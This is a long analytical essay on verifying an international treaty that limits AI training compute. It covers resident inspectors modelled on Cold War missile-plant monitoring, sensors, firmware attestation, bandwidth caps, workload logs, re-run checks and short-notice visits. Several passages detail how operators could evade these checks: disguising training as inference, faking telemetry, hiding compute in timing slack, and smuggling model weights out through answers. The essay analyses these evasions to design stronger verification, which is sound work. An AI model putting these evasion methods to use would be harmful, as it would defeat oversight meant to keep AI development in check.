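Even a flawless inspection could miss a treaty violation from the week before, because the chips could all still be in place and look the same, with every seal intact. If inspectors came every 90 days, 100,000 H100s running at the assumed speed could perform about 7.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP between visits, some 770 times the prohibited amount.

The number of chips at a data center limits how much it could have computed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* distinguishes confirming that declared work was what the operator claimed from confirming that no other work took place at a known data center. For the second task, inspectors need to know how many chips there are, how fast they run and how long they ran, to check whether the declared work adds up to the expected total. They also need records or sensor readings from the whole period between visits. Scher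 and colleagues think chip owners could bypass today's remote monitoring technology. They conclude that until it matures, the agency would probably need either continuous on-site monitoring or proof that the chips were switched off.

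## Resident inspectors and continuous monitoring of entrances

An agency could monitor a data center between quarterly visits by keeping people or instruments there permanently. The United States and the Soviet Union did this at two missile plants under the INF Treaty, and American inspectors lived outside one of them for 21 years.

### The gates at Votkinsk and Magna

The treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, including the Soviet SS-20. The plant at Votkinsk had assembled SS-20s and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. According to an official history, the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railcars. The clearest difference was in the second stage, which was 2.87 meters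 long in the SS-20 and 3.07 meters long in the SS-25, so American inspectors had to detect a 20-centimeter difference inside a closed canister.

Article XI of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty) gave each side the right to monitor the other's plant for 13 years. The right would lapse if, after the second year, neither side assembled missiles of this kind for 12 months in a row. The United States made no such missile, so for reciprocity it let Soviet inspectors monitor a plant at Magna, Utah, that had produced rocket motors for the Pershing II, which the treaty banned. Each side could station up to 30 inspectors, who could watch the exits and patrol the fence but not enter the plant.

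The inspection protocol, in the copy kept by the Federation of American Scientists, allowed one main gate and at most two other exits, which the inspectors fitted with sensors. Inspectors could weigh and measure every vehicle that left. A vehicle too small or too light to hold a banned missile could leave without further inspection. If a vehicle was large enough but the host said it held no missile, inspectors could look inside, and the host had to prove that any large container was harmless. If the host declared a missile, inspectors could weigh and measure the canister and produce an image of its contents. Eight times a year, they could also have a canister opened to look inside.

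Those eight openings were a weak deterrent on their own. If a plant ships 80 missiles a year and one is a banned type, eight random openings have a 10 percent chance of finding it. If ten of the 80 are banned, the chance of finding at least one rises to about two in three. This helps explain why the United States wanted an image of every missile.

The work was monotonous. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*, each shift there at first had a duty officer and three inspectors, who worked in pairs and walked a perimeter of 4.7 kilometers. At Magna, 400 to 500 vehicles went in and out each week, and the Soviet inspectors at first used a tape measure and a fixed rod, according to the Federation. Most of the Americans who ran the equipment at Votkinsk worked for a contractor, Hughes, which also sent cooks and medical staff. A nurse who joined them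 in 1991 described 12-hour shifts and a living area of about 2.5 acres, which nobody could leave without asking a day ahead.

### The dispute over the X-ray machine

The American imaging system, CargoScan, X-rayed railcars as a cable pulled them through a building beside the gate. The treaty already granted the right to use such equipment, but Soviet officials still had to approve the technical documents and operating procedures, and Soviet engineers had to finish the buildings. In December 1989 the two governments signed a memorandum that settled most of the details. The Americans installed the X-ray source the following month and declared the system ready.

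Soviet officials questioned the X-ray safety procedures and the storage of the magnetic tapes, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Moscow Times (2015) adds that they were still getting used to having 30 Americans at the gate of one of their most secret factories. They also feared that X-rays would reveal details of the SS-25, which the treaty did not restrict.

On March 1, 1990, a railcar carrying a missile left the plant, and the American commander asked to scan it. The Soviets refused, and both sides agreed to leave it in a building in the American compound while their governments talked. On March 9, plant officials announced that they would take it away. The commander could not stop them, but he had photographs taken and had the canister opened, which the Soviets allowed. Two more railcars left that day without a scan. Secretary of State James Baker protested to the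 Soviet foreign minister, and experts from both countries spent five days at the plant. By the end of March, CargoScan was running under revised procedures.

Almost 22 months had passed since the treaty took effect. The older methods had covered part of the gap, and the canister openings were especially useful when the new machine was not in use. An agency that monitored chips would need its treaty to specify in advance a similar fallback for any sensor whose design the parties had not yet approved.

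### What it cost and how it ended

The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990) estimated what the United States paid at both plants. Setting up the post at Votkinsk cost $45 million to $50 million and running it cost $10 million to $20 million a year, in 1990 dollars. CargoScan cost about $40 million, including development. Hosting the Soviet inspectors at Magna cost more, at $105 million to $110 million initially and $20 million to $30 million a year after that. The government reportedly spent about $100 million protecting communications around Magna from Soviet eavesdropping, even though the inspectors had no right to enter the plant.

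The INF monitoring ended on May 31, 2001, when its 13-year term ran out. Americans stayed at Votkinsk under START I, whose monitoring there had begun in January 1995. *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a 2007 fact sheet from the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, describes the changes from the INF rules. START I did not allow X-ray images, but monitors could record a unique identifier on each missile. A chip agency would record serial numbers in much the same way. Under the US State Department's *Procedures for Continuous Monitoring*, an annex to the treaty, the host had to announce any object above a certain size at least 30 minutes before it reached the gate.

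START I also provided for monitoring at Pavlograd in Ukraine, where it lasted about five months, and at Promontory in Utah. Russia lost its right to monitor Promontory in April 2001 because the United States had stopped making the missile assembled there. From June 2001, the United States was monitoring a plant in Russia without any Russian monitoring of a plant in the United States.

Russia wanted American monitors out of the Votkinsk missile plant, and Arms Control Wonk's *Revisiting Votkinsk* (2009) relays reports that the Bush administration had agreed to this in November 2008. The last monitors left on December 4, 2009, the day before START I expired. RIA Novosti's *Russia opposes monitoring of missile plants under new deal with U.S* (2009) quotes a source who said that Russia would not accept plant monitoring in the next treaty either. The United States lost a useful way to count mobile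 missiles. Brookings' *The End of START* explains that these missiles are hard to count once they are in the field, but inspectors at Votkinsk could count them as they left the factory. New START, the 2010 successor, only required notice within 48 hours when a missile left a plant, according to NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*.

### Cameras, seals and resident regulators

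The IAEA monitors too many sites to station inspectors at most of them, so it installs monitoring equipment. Its cameras take pictures at set intervals or when something in view changes. They sign each picture digitally so that inspectors can detect tampering, and they have batteries in case the power fails. Inspectors collect the pictures on their next visit, or the camera transmits them if the state agrees. A simple seal shows only that somebody has opened it, while an electronic seal, which sends light through a loop of optical fiber, also records the time of each opening. At reactors that refuel while running, radiation detectors count the spent fuel bundles as they come out. The IAEA can use this equipment only while the host state consents, and in 2022 Iran withdrew its consent for a number of cameras.

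The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, relies more on people. Since the late 1970s it has stationed resident inspectors at power plants, normally at least two per site. The inspectors have an office at the plant and can immediately go anywhere regular employees can, and staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. They choose what to look at, read records, sit in on meetings and sometimes visit at night, but they do not stand guard around the clock.

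Resident inspectors can still miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel down to a thin lining. The corrosion had gone on for years while resident inspectors worked at the site. American regulators also have an advantage that an international agency would lack. They are under the same government as the operator, so the operator has little reason to treat them as spies.

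### The same equipment at a data center

The gate at the declared data center with 100,000 H100s would be harder to monitor than the one at Votkinsk. Inspectors at Votkinsk could let most vehicles through without searching them because a missile stage needs a railcar or a heavy truck. An H100 module fits in a backpack, and 17 of them make a covered chip cluster, so the agency would have to search bags as well as trucks. It would also have to check what comes in, which the missile inspectors did not do, because undeclared chips would add computing power missing from the register.

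The simplest arrangement would send all hardware through one loading dock. The MIRI draft requires 14 days' notice of chip transfers, so inspectors could have the serial numbers before a truck arrived and check them against the chips as staff unpacked the crates. Inspectors would need to take more care with removals. If one chip in twenty failed each year, technicians would remove about 14 a day, and inspectors who left two days of removals unchecked could lose track of enough chips for an undeclared cluster.

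Inside the halls, cameras could cover the front and back of each row of racks, angled away from screens. Electronic seals on the rack doors would partly solve the problem of routine repairs, since the agency could match each recorded opening to a maintenance job and check the images from that minute. If an opening matched no job, inspectors would know which rack to check.

Meters on the power supply would show when the chips were busy. The cooling system offers an independent check, because nearly all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat:

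heat removed (kW) = water flow (kg per second) × 4.2 × temperature rise (°C)

Removing 100 megawatts of heat with water that warms by 10°C would take about 2,400 kilograms of water per second. If the power meter read much lower than the cooling meter, somebody might have tampered with the power meter or brought in a second power supply. But a 1 percent error at a site this large is a megawatt, roughly the draw of 1,000 H100s, so the meters would probably miss a hidden rack, though they could reveal a hidden hall.

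Network meters could measure the volume of traffic on every fiber that enters the building without reading its contents. Heavy, steady traffic between two sites might be a sign of a training run split between them. Meters on the links between racks would be more useful for spotting training inside the building.

The number of people needed depends on how much of this work the sensors do. The estimates below assume that an inspector works 1,700 hours a year after leave and training. A year has 8,760 hours, so staffing one post around the clock takes just over five people. The first estimate assumes that inspectors work in pairs, as the Americans did at Votkinsk. The smaller estimate assumes that the dock opens for ten hours each weekday and stays sealed otherwise, that inspectors patrol only during those hours, and that one monitoring room serves ten sites.

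| Task | People on duty | Staff, around the clock | Staff, leaner version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate and loading dock | 2 | 10.3 | 3.1 |
| Cameras and meters | 1 | 5.2 | 0.5 |
| Halls, seals and fence | 2 | 10.3 | 3.1 |
| Managers, interpreters, technicians and register staff | 8, or 4 in the leaner version | 8 | 4 |
| Total | | about 34 | about 11 |

The larger figure is close to the 30 people each side could keep at a missile plant. At today's prices, the Votkinsk post would cost roughly $25 million to $50 million a year, or 1 to 2 percent of the cost of this data center's chips. That seems affordable for one site. If all 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's count were in sites of this size, the agency would need about 6,900 people, or 2,200 in the leaner version. IAEA inspectors spent 14,000 days in the field in 2023, which would staff the round-the-clock posts at fewer than three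 sites.

Permanent inspectors cost much more per chip at small clusters. Staffing a single post around the clock at a site with 17 H100s would probably cost more each year than the chips did. Permanent inspectors therefore only make sense if states first move their chips into a few large sites, which the MIRI draft allows the technical body to demand.

### What a gate check cannot verify

Portal monitoring worked at Votkinsk because a missile is no use to an army until it leaves the factory, and it has to leave by a gate. American inspectors could therefore learn what they needed without seeing the assembly line.

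A trained model does not have to pass through the gate. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. A 100-gigabit-per-second fiber link could transmit it in 16 seconds, and it would fit on a memory card the size of a fingernail. It may also never leave, because the chips that trained it can run it for users anywhere. With a perfect gate check, inspectors could confirm which chips were in the building but not what those chips had computed.

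Power meters do not solve this problem, because a busy chip draws power whether it is training a model or answering questions. A prohibited training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would use about 280 megawatt-hours, only 0.03 percent of what the site would use in a year at full load.

Power meters are much more useful if the chips are supposed to be off. Any large computation would then raise the load from almost nothing, and seals on the switchgear would give a second warning. Permanent monitoring could therefore enforce the MIRI draft's switch-off rule better than almost any other rule in the draft. If the chips are on, the agency has to examine the work they are doing, through the operator's records and the chips' software.

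### Written approval by American and Chinese inspectors

The MIRI draft goes beyond monitoring entrances and calls for continuous on-site verification of chip use. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need ongoing physical access to the chips at first. Under Article IV, American and Chinese inspectors on site must also approve each monitored training run in writing, after checking that its code uses only techniques on the AI Technique Whitelist. Either inspector can refuse or demand changes. During the run, the technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it sees worrying capabilities.

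This gives the inspectors far more power than the missile monitors had. The American commander at Votkinsk could photograph a departing railcar and complain, but the plant did not need his signature to ship it. Article IV sets no deadline for a decision and does not limit the grounds for refusal, so an inspector could hold up a legitimate run indefinitely without formally rejecting it. The rule applies in every member country, so a quarrel between Washington and Beijing could stall a project at a hospital group in France or a carmaker in Japan.

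Even honest inspectors could become a bottleneck. The declared data center could finish a run of 10²² FLOP in under two minutes, so reviewing the code would take far longer than running it. The draft would help by letting the technical body presume approval for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other work it considers safe. Requiring inspectors to decide within a few days and give written reasons would help more. The operator also keeps control of the machines, so withholding a signature will not prevent an unapproved run unless inspectors can detect it.

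Espionage is a more serious risk here than it was at Magna. The inspectors see the training code and data, though staff may supervise and log their access to the data. They are banned from carrying data out of the building, but they can still remember what they have read. The whitelist limits the damage somewhat, since both governments will already know the approved techniques in outline. It does not protect customers' data or the many small engineering choices that make one company's training cheaper than another's.

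The host can protect itself partly by objecting to individual inspectors. Under the INF Treaty, a government had 20 days to turn down a proposed resident inspector, and it could later have one removed for breaking the rules. Frequent objections would be another way to obstruct inspections, so a treaty would need to limit them or require the inspecting side to keep a list of replacements.

People who live beside a site for months may also grow too friendly with its owners. For this reason, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has traditionally moved its resident inspectors after at most seven years. The monitors at Votkinsk in 2007 typically stayed between three and 18 weeks. The INF Treaty made the inspecting side, rather than the host, pay for its inspectors' food and lodging. The drawback of short postings is that newcomers know less about what is normal at the site.

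Requiring two signatures may protect less against bribery than it seems to. At an American data center, the American inspector represents the country that benefits from the run, as the Chinese inspector does at a Chinese site. The host therefore needs to win over only the other inspector. An inspector from the technical body, with no stake in either country's industry, would be a useful third signatory.

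### Sensors in place of people

Sensors could ease several of these problems. They avoid the lapses in attention that boredom can cause on a night shift, and a meter that reports only a total cannot disclose code. Scher and colleagues want the parties to develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips. The finer control these provide would let operators use more of their chips for safe purposes, with fewer inspections. It might also suit governments that would accept a sealed device in a data center but not a rival's officials.

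The objection is that today's chips were not built to resist tampering by their owners. Scher and colleagues say that remote attestation, in which a chip proves to a distant computer what software it is running, is at an early stage. They add that owners could evade some controls by not updating the chips' firmware. An owner has physical possession, plenty of time and possibly the help of an intelligence service. If the owner finds a way to make a chip send false reports, the same method may work on every chip of that model.

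This objection is much weaker against cameras, seals and meters, because the agency could build them itself and both governments could examine the designs. The dispute over CargoScan suggests that agreeing on the designs may take years, so the work would have to begin before a treaty took effect. The parties would also need a rule for equipment failures. If a camera at a nuclear store fails for three hours, inspectors can often check whether any material is missing by measuring it again. At the declared data center, three hours is long enough for a prohibited run, and counting the chips afterwards would not reveal it. The safest rule would be to cut power to the affected chips whenever monitoring stopped, but operators would resist this because a faulty cable could then shut down their business.

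## Access to workload records, firmware and configurations

Inspectors can count the chips in a data center and guard its doors without knowing what the chips are computing. To find out, they need information from the machines or the people who run them. Operators will share some of this information far more readily than the rest, so a treaty has to define how much inspectors may demand. The table lists six levels of access, from least to most intrusive, and how far each had progressed by late 2026.

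| Inspectors may | They can conclude | What this exposes | How an operator could cheat | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count hardware | The most the site could have computed | Size and layout of the site | Replicas, hidden rooms | Similar counts are routine in nuclear inspection |
| Measure power, heat and network traffic | Whether chips are busy, and often whether they are training | Patterns of use, possibly a model's design | Disguise training as permitted work | Laboratory tests on single chips |
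| Read configurations and firmware | What the machines are set up to do | Network design, security weaknesses | Change settings afterwards, forge a chip's report | Identity and location checks in commercial use |
| Read workload logs | Whether declared jobs account for the chips' time | Customers, projects, schedules | Invent jobs or breakdowns | Designs and a software simulation |
| Examine code, data and model copies | Whether a declared run uses permitted methods | Trade secrets, personal data, the model itself | Show one program and run another | Treaty proposals |
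| Re-run samples of declared work | Whether the logs are true | The same material, though perhaps only to a sealed machine | Falsify too few records for the sample to catch | Tests on models of up to 30 billion parameters |

The levels depend on each other. A log, for example, is useful only to inspectors who already know how many chips it should cover.

### Measuring power from outside the chip

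Nvidia's data center chips report their own power draw, temperature, memory use and similar readings. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine such readings, taken once a second, to recognize training without access to code, data or model parameters. According to *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), the method was 98 percent accurate across nine types of chip, but detection fell to 43 percent when training was disguised by mixing inference with short bursts of low-rank adaptation, a form of training that updates only a small fraction of a model's parameters.

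A more basic problem is that the operator's own software collects these readings. An operator could invent them or replay a recording of an authorized job, as Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They instead clamped a current probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. Training has a recognizable power pattern. The chip repeatedly runs data through the model, works backward to calculate corrections, and updates the parameters. Memory speed limits the update, so power draw dips briefly at that step, which does not happen during inference.

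Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, using five-second recordings of 17 models and 25 other programs. It detected low-rank adaptation mixed with inference 48 to 88 percent of the time, and at least 98 percent of the time once they added a rule for detecting the dip. The four disguises they tested also reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent.

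Kimpson instead recorded the current drawn by one H200 while it ran permitted work, and programmed a monitor to flag anything that looked different. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training that he had hidden in declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. It needed no examples of cheating, but the recordings had to contain only permitted work. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm level, the monitor completely missed the hardest disguise to detect, in which training and inference shared the chip. It still recognized undisguised training, so testing it with that alone would not have revealed the fault.

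Inspectors would therefore have to supervise these recordings and later test the monitor by running disguised training of their own. Kimpson used one small model on one chip, but a commercial data center runs many models under changing loads, so inspectors would need a recording of each kind of work.

Power is also a loose guide to how much a chip has computed:

energy used = operations × energy per operation + overhead

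The operator can affect the energy used per operation through the number format, the data and the chip's voltage. A cheating operator can therefore do the declared work with less energy and use the energy saved for hidden work. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied this on Nvidia A100s, an older chip. If every uncertainty favors the cheat, even a perfect meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a faster number format than declared work. They also constructed a schedule that hid at least 41 percent. With further restrictions, including a right to repeat the declared work, the 116 percent bound fell to 5.9 percent.

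If the same shares applied to the declared data center with 100,000 H100s, an operator could finish a prohibited run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours with 41 percent of the site's capacity, or in two days with only 5.9 percent.

### Checking firmware

Firmware is the low-level software that a chip loads when it starts. To check it remotely, the agency sends the chip a random number. The chip calculates a short fingerprint of its firmware, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters the firmware. It then signs the hash and the random number with a secret key stored in its circuits. The agency verifies the signature and compares the hash with those of approved versions. Because the number is new each time, the operator cannot reuse an old answer.

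A correct answer shows which firmware the chip loaded, but not what the chip then computed, unless the approved firmware also keeps a record. An operator who extracts the secret key can forge answers, and a supplier may have built a weakness into the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of ways to check chips during design and manufacture, which concluded that no single technique was sufficient against a highly capable opponent.

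The closest tool in large-scale use is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which covers more than 100,000 data center chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia will require specialized AI cloud companies outside the United States to install it, to confirm the identity and location of chips during American export-control inspections. This information would help an agency check a chip register but would not show whether the chips were training a model.

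China is unlikely to trust a tool that an American company controls. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) reports that Nvidia drew a rebuke in 2025 after American lawmakers suggested tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely. The MIRI draft could revive that dispute because it permits an on-chip mechanism that would let the Executive Council disable chips if it could not verify compliance.

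### Limiting the bandwidth between chips

Inspectors could also restrict what the machines can do. Training needs more bandwidth than inference because the chips repeatedly exchange updates to the model's parameters, whereas a group of chips answering questions needs to send out little besides text. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes dividing a data center into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to code, but it remains a proposal.

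Suppose the agency limits each group of 128 chips to one gigabit per second. Cankaya and colleagues assume that a chip produces 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, and that streaming each one to a customer takes about 200 bytes. The group would then need about 0.4 gigabits per second, well within the limit. In training, the corrections that groups exchange for a model with 100 billion parameters come to about 200 gigabytes, which would take 27 minutes to send. If a training run needed 100,000 such exchanges, the transfers alone would take about five years.

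An operator could get around part of this limit by exchanging corrections less often or compressing them, so the MIRI draft also restricts research into training methods that spread the work over many sites. The operator could also connect groups with an extra cable or change a setting on a network switch. Slow cables limit the connection more reliably than switch settings do, because somebody has to physically replace them.

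The bigger difficulty for the MIRI draft is its low threshold. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, a group of 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three months without using the slow links. In nine days, it could pass the draft's limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of an existing model. Groups of 16 would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but an H100 has only 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model would nearly fill such a group's memory before processing any queries. Bandwidth limits therefore work much better against very large training runs than against the smallest ones that the draft prohibits.

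### Logs and the chips' time

A workload log lists which jobs ran on which chips and for how long. Inspectors can use it for what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, in which the operator shows that the declared jobs leave too little chip time for a violation. The declared data center has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 281,000 of them, or 0.13 percent, so the operator would have to account for more than 99.87 percent of chip time to rule one out.

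Breakdowns alone could use up that margin. Cankaya and colleagues derive a rate of about one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model. At that rate, the data center would have some 4,300 failures in 90 days. If each failure took an eight-chip server offline for eight hours, the data center would lose about 276,000 chip-hours, nearly enough for a prohibited run. An operator could report servers as broken while secretly using them for training. Inspectors would need to compare the reported breakdowns with power readings from the same racks, because a server that is switched off draws almost no power.

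Hashes and signatures make a log harder to rewrite. The operator gives the agency a hash of each record when the record is made, and keeps the record itself. If inspectors later ask for the record, they can recalculate its hash to see whether anyone has changed it. A signature shows which device produced the record. Neither proves that the record was true when it was made, so it is better if equipment outside the operator's control writes part of the log.

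Cankaya and colleagues have designed such equipment for the data entering and leaving a data center. Their device calculates hashes of all the traffic, and the inspectors receive only those hashes. Optical splitters give the operator a copy of everything the device sends to the inspectors, so the operator can confirm that no secrets leave with the hashes. The two sides do not have to trust the same processor. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built the hardware, and their software simulation ran at about 39 megabits per second, while a single link at the edge of a data center typically carries 100 gigabits per second. The device would also miss a model that the operator trained and kept inside the building.

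Scher and Thiergart describe a more intrusive device. A secure processor, placed beside each AI chip, could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared job. They estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cautions that the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware around the chip.

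### Missile telemetry under START I

Governments have shared performance data before. Under START I, which took effect in 1994, the United States and Russia exchanged almost all the telemetry from missile test flights, meaning the measurements transmitted by sensors on the missile. Each side used the other's data to check whether a missile's performance matched what the treaty allowed. As Scher and colleagues note, the treaty's telemetry protocol also required each side to supply any playback equipment and formatting information the other needed to interpret the data. A chip treaty would need a similar rule, since an operator could otherwise hand over complete logs in a format nobody else could read.

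The precedent is weaker in other respects. A missile test was a separate event that the other government could observe with its own radars and satellites. The missile also sent its readings by radio, so the other government could try to record them directly and compare them with the data it received later. Outsiders have no comparable way to pick up the internal readings of a chip in a data center. They could measure its power supply, but only with equipment inside the building.

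Engineers can work out a good deal about a missile's capabilities from its acceleration, but it is harder to identify a computing job from its power use because very different jobs can use the same amount. Disclosing the code and data from a training run would also help a rival more than disclosing missile flight data did, because the rival would have most of what it needed to repeat the run. A rival with flight data still had to learn how to build the missile.

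### Re-running a sample of the work

Inspectors can check a log by repeating some of the work it records. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a method that divides a job into blocks and records the model's state at the start and end of each. The checker loads a block's starting state, repeats the calculations and compares the result with the recorded end state. It runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor designed to keep the machine's owner from reading or altering the work. Each check needs only the start and end states of its own block, so several machines can check different blocks at the same time.

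The checker accepts small differences between the results, because computers round long numbers and two machines that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different totals. The operator must hand over the hashes of all its records before the agency draws the sample. Otherwise, the operator could prepare correct records only for the blocks it knew inspectors would check.

As with counting chips, a random sample is enough. If a share p of the records is false and inspectors check k of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

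1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose each record at the declared data center covers one hour of work on one eight-chip server. The site's 12,500 servers would produce 27 million records in 90 days. A secret run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 35,000 server-hours, so if the operator disguised it with invented jobs, 0.13 percent of the records would be false. To have a 95 percent chance of finding a false record, inspectors would need to re-run the work behind about 2,300 records.

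| Size of the secret run | False records | Share of all records | Records to re-run | Servers needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 35,000 | 0.13 percent | 2,300 | 2 |
| 10²³ FLOP | 3,500 | 0.013 percent | 23,000 | 11 |
| 10²² FLOP | 350 | 0.0013 percent | 230,000 | 107 |

This check takes little compute. Two servers could check a 12,500-server site for the largest violation, and checking for the smallest would take less than 1 percent of the site's capacity. The practical difficulty is where to put the checking servers, because they need the operator's code, parameters and data, and to repeat an answer they also need the customer's question. Scher and Thiergart envisage a data center that both governments trust not to leak any of this, which they call "a tall order". The data center would also need more than two servers if the declared jobs had run on hundreds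 of servers working together.

A re-run can also fail to expose a violation. Suppose the operator finishes the declared job in 54 minutes, reports an hour, and uses the other six minutes for secret training. The results will still match, so inspectors also have to time the re-run and decide how much delay to accept as normal. If they allow 10 percent, the operator can hide the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, enough for a prohibited run in 28 hours. Baker and colleagues list estimating how fast a given job should run as an unsolved research problem.

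Re-running is better developed for inference than for large training runs. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the checker needs the random numbers that the operator used. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, tested such checks on models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. They wanted to stop an attacker from smuggling a model out of a data center by hiding its parameters in ordinary answers. Rounding differences still let an attacker hide a little data, which Cankaya and colleagues put at about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, an attacker could extract a one-terabyte model in under three days from a data center with 200,000 chips all serving customers.

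Software that gives identical results every time would close most of this gap. Cankaya and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek published such software for one of its leading models in 2026. Better statistical tests also help. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) presents one that inspectors can repeat after every answer without accumulating false alarms. Some attackers who hid only a few hundredths of a bit per token still escaped detection for at least 250 answers, which is enough to leak a short secret but too slow to move a large model quickly.

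### Code, data and model copies in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft uses nearly every level of access. For all declared chip clusters, Article VII lets the technical body measure power, heat and network traffic, require operators to declare their workloads, and have some of those workloads rerun. The body can also limit bandwidth, processing speed or the number formats that chips may use.

Article IV goes further for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The state must report all the training code and data in advance, and the technical body may ask for any other documents about the run. Its staff can review the material at the data center or through a secure channel the body has approved, with protections against copying. If the staff cannot see enough, the body may refuse the run. The body also approves a set of small changes in advance, and developers must report any of these they make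 during training.

Inspectors need this access to enforce the AI Technique Whitelist, because they cannot tell from power readings whether a program uses an approved training method. They also cannot predict what the finished model will do from its code alone. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) makes this point about military models, whose code and parameters do not reveal whether they would escalate a conflict. The technical body can therefore request checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model, and test them during training. Inspectors can also start from one checkpoint and see whether the submitted code produces the next, which helps show that the operator ran that code. However, Baker and colleagues say researchers still need ways to detect code and data written to fool such partial re-runs.

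The technical body can require the state to hand over checkpoints, including the finished model, so the ban on taking data or storage devices off-site protects the operator less than it seems to. A checkpoint is more valuable to a thief than most of the code, because anyone with enough chips can run it. The draft leaves monitoring details to an annex, which could require staff to test checkpoints on machines inside the data center and delete all results except an agreed summary.

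### Hardware access or record access

Some governments may accept only measurements of the hardware. With power probes and bandwidth limits, an operator does not have to show its code to a rival's inspectors, and the agency can own the equipment. This approach would especially appeal to companies whose main advantage is a cheaper way to train models. Fewer people would also handle customers' data.

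Hardware measurements can still reveal secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which researchers used physical signals to recover a model's design and even its parameters. The agency could reduce this risk by recording less detail. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier lost little accuracy when they kept only one in 256 measurements, so inspectors may not need the fastest probes.

The argument for access to records is that many violations look like permitted computing from outside. Under the MIRI draft, a run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP is legal if it uses only approved techniques and illegal otherwise. The technical body may also allow a medical model to exceed 10²⁴ FLOP. A power meter cannot distinguish these cases. Similarly, an alarm from Kimpson's monitor shows only that the chip did something undeclared, and the alarm went off almost continuously during undeclared but ordinary non-AI computing.

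AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* favors broad access. It proposes that inspectors use digital information and also work alongside staff in laboratories and data centers, where they could examine equipment and question employees. A secret run would then be much harder to organize, because the operator would have to deceive inspectors who knew its business well. The inspectors would also learn the operator's methods in detail.

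The MIRI draft leaves room for compromise because it lets the technical body use different methods at different sites, with more automation and less physical access at sensitive ones. Data centers that only run existing models could have power probes, bandwidth limits and occasional re-runs on a sealed machine. Inspectors would read code and data only where training takes place. If states confined monitored training to a few sites, most operators would never have to show their code to a foreign official. A stricter treaty could avoid code review by banning every training run above 10²² FLOP, but it would also prohibit the medical and other specialized models that the draft tries to protect.

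## Short-notice visits and how much notice is too much

Sensors and records cover only the rooms and machines that the agency already knows about. If a satellite picture shows a new building inside the fence of a declared data center, or the power readings do not match the log, inspectors need to visit before the operator can remove what they came to see. The nearest nuclear precedent is complementary access under the Additional Protocol, which allows IAEA inspectors to visit, usually with 24 hours' notice and in some cases with two hours' notice.

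### Where inspectors may go, and why

The model text of the protocol, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), allows complementary access for three purposes. Inspectors may check that a place holds no undeclared nuclear material or activity, even without a suspicion. They may also try to resolve a question about a state's declaration or an inconsistency in it, or confirm that a closed facility really is closed. They may visit only the places allowed for their purpose and do only what is allowed at each place.

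| Place | Purpose | What inspectors may do | If the state cannot give access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any building on a nuclear site | Check for undeclared material or activity | Look, take environmental samples, measure radiation, apply seals | No alternative |
| Uranium mines, certain uranium stocks, nuclear waste | Check for undeclared material or activity | Look, count items, measure and sample, read records of the material | No alternative |
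| Closed nuclear facilities | Confirm closure | Same as on a nuclear site | No alternative |
| Declared research sites and equipment factories | Settle a question | Look, take environmental samples, measure radiation, read production and shipping records | Other means |
| Any other place the IAEA names | Settle a question | Take environmental samples; look around and measure radiation only if the samples do not settle it | An adjacent place or other means |

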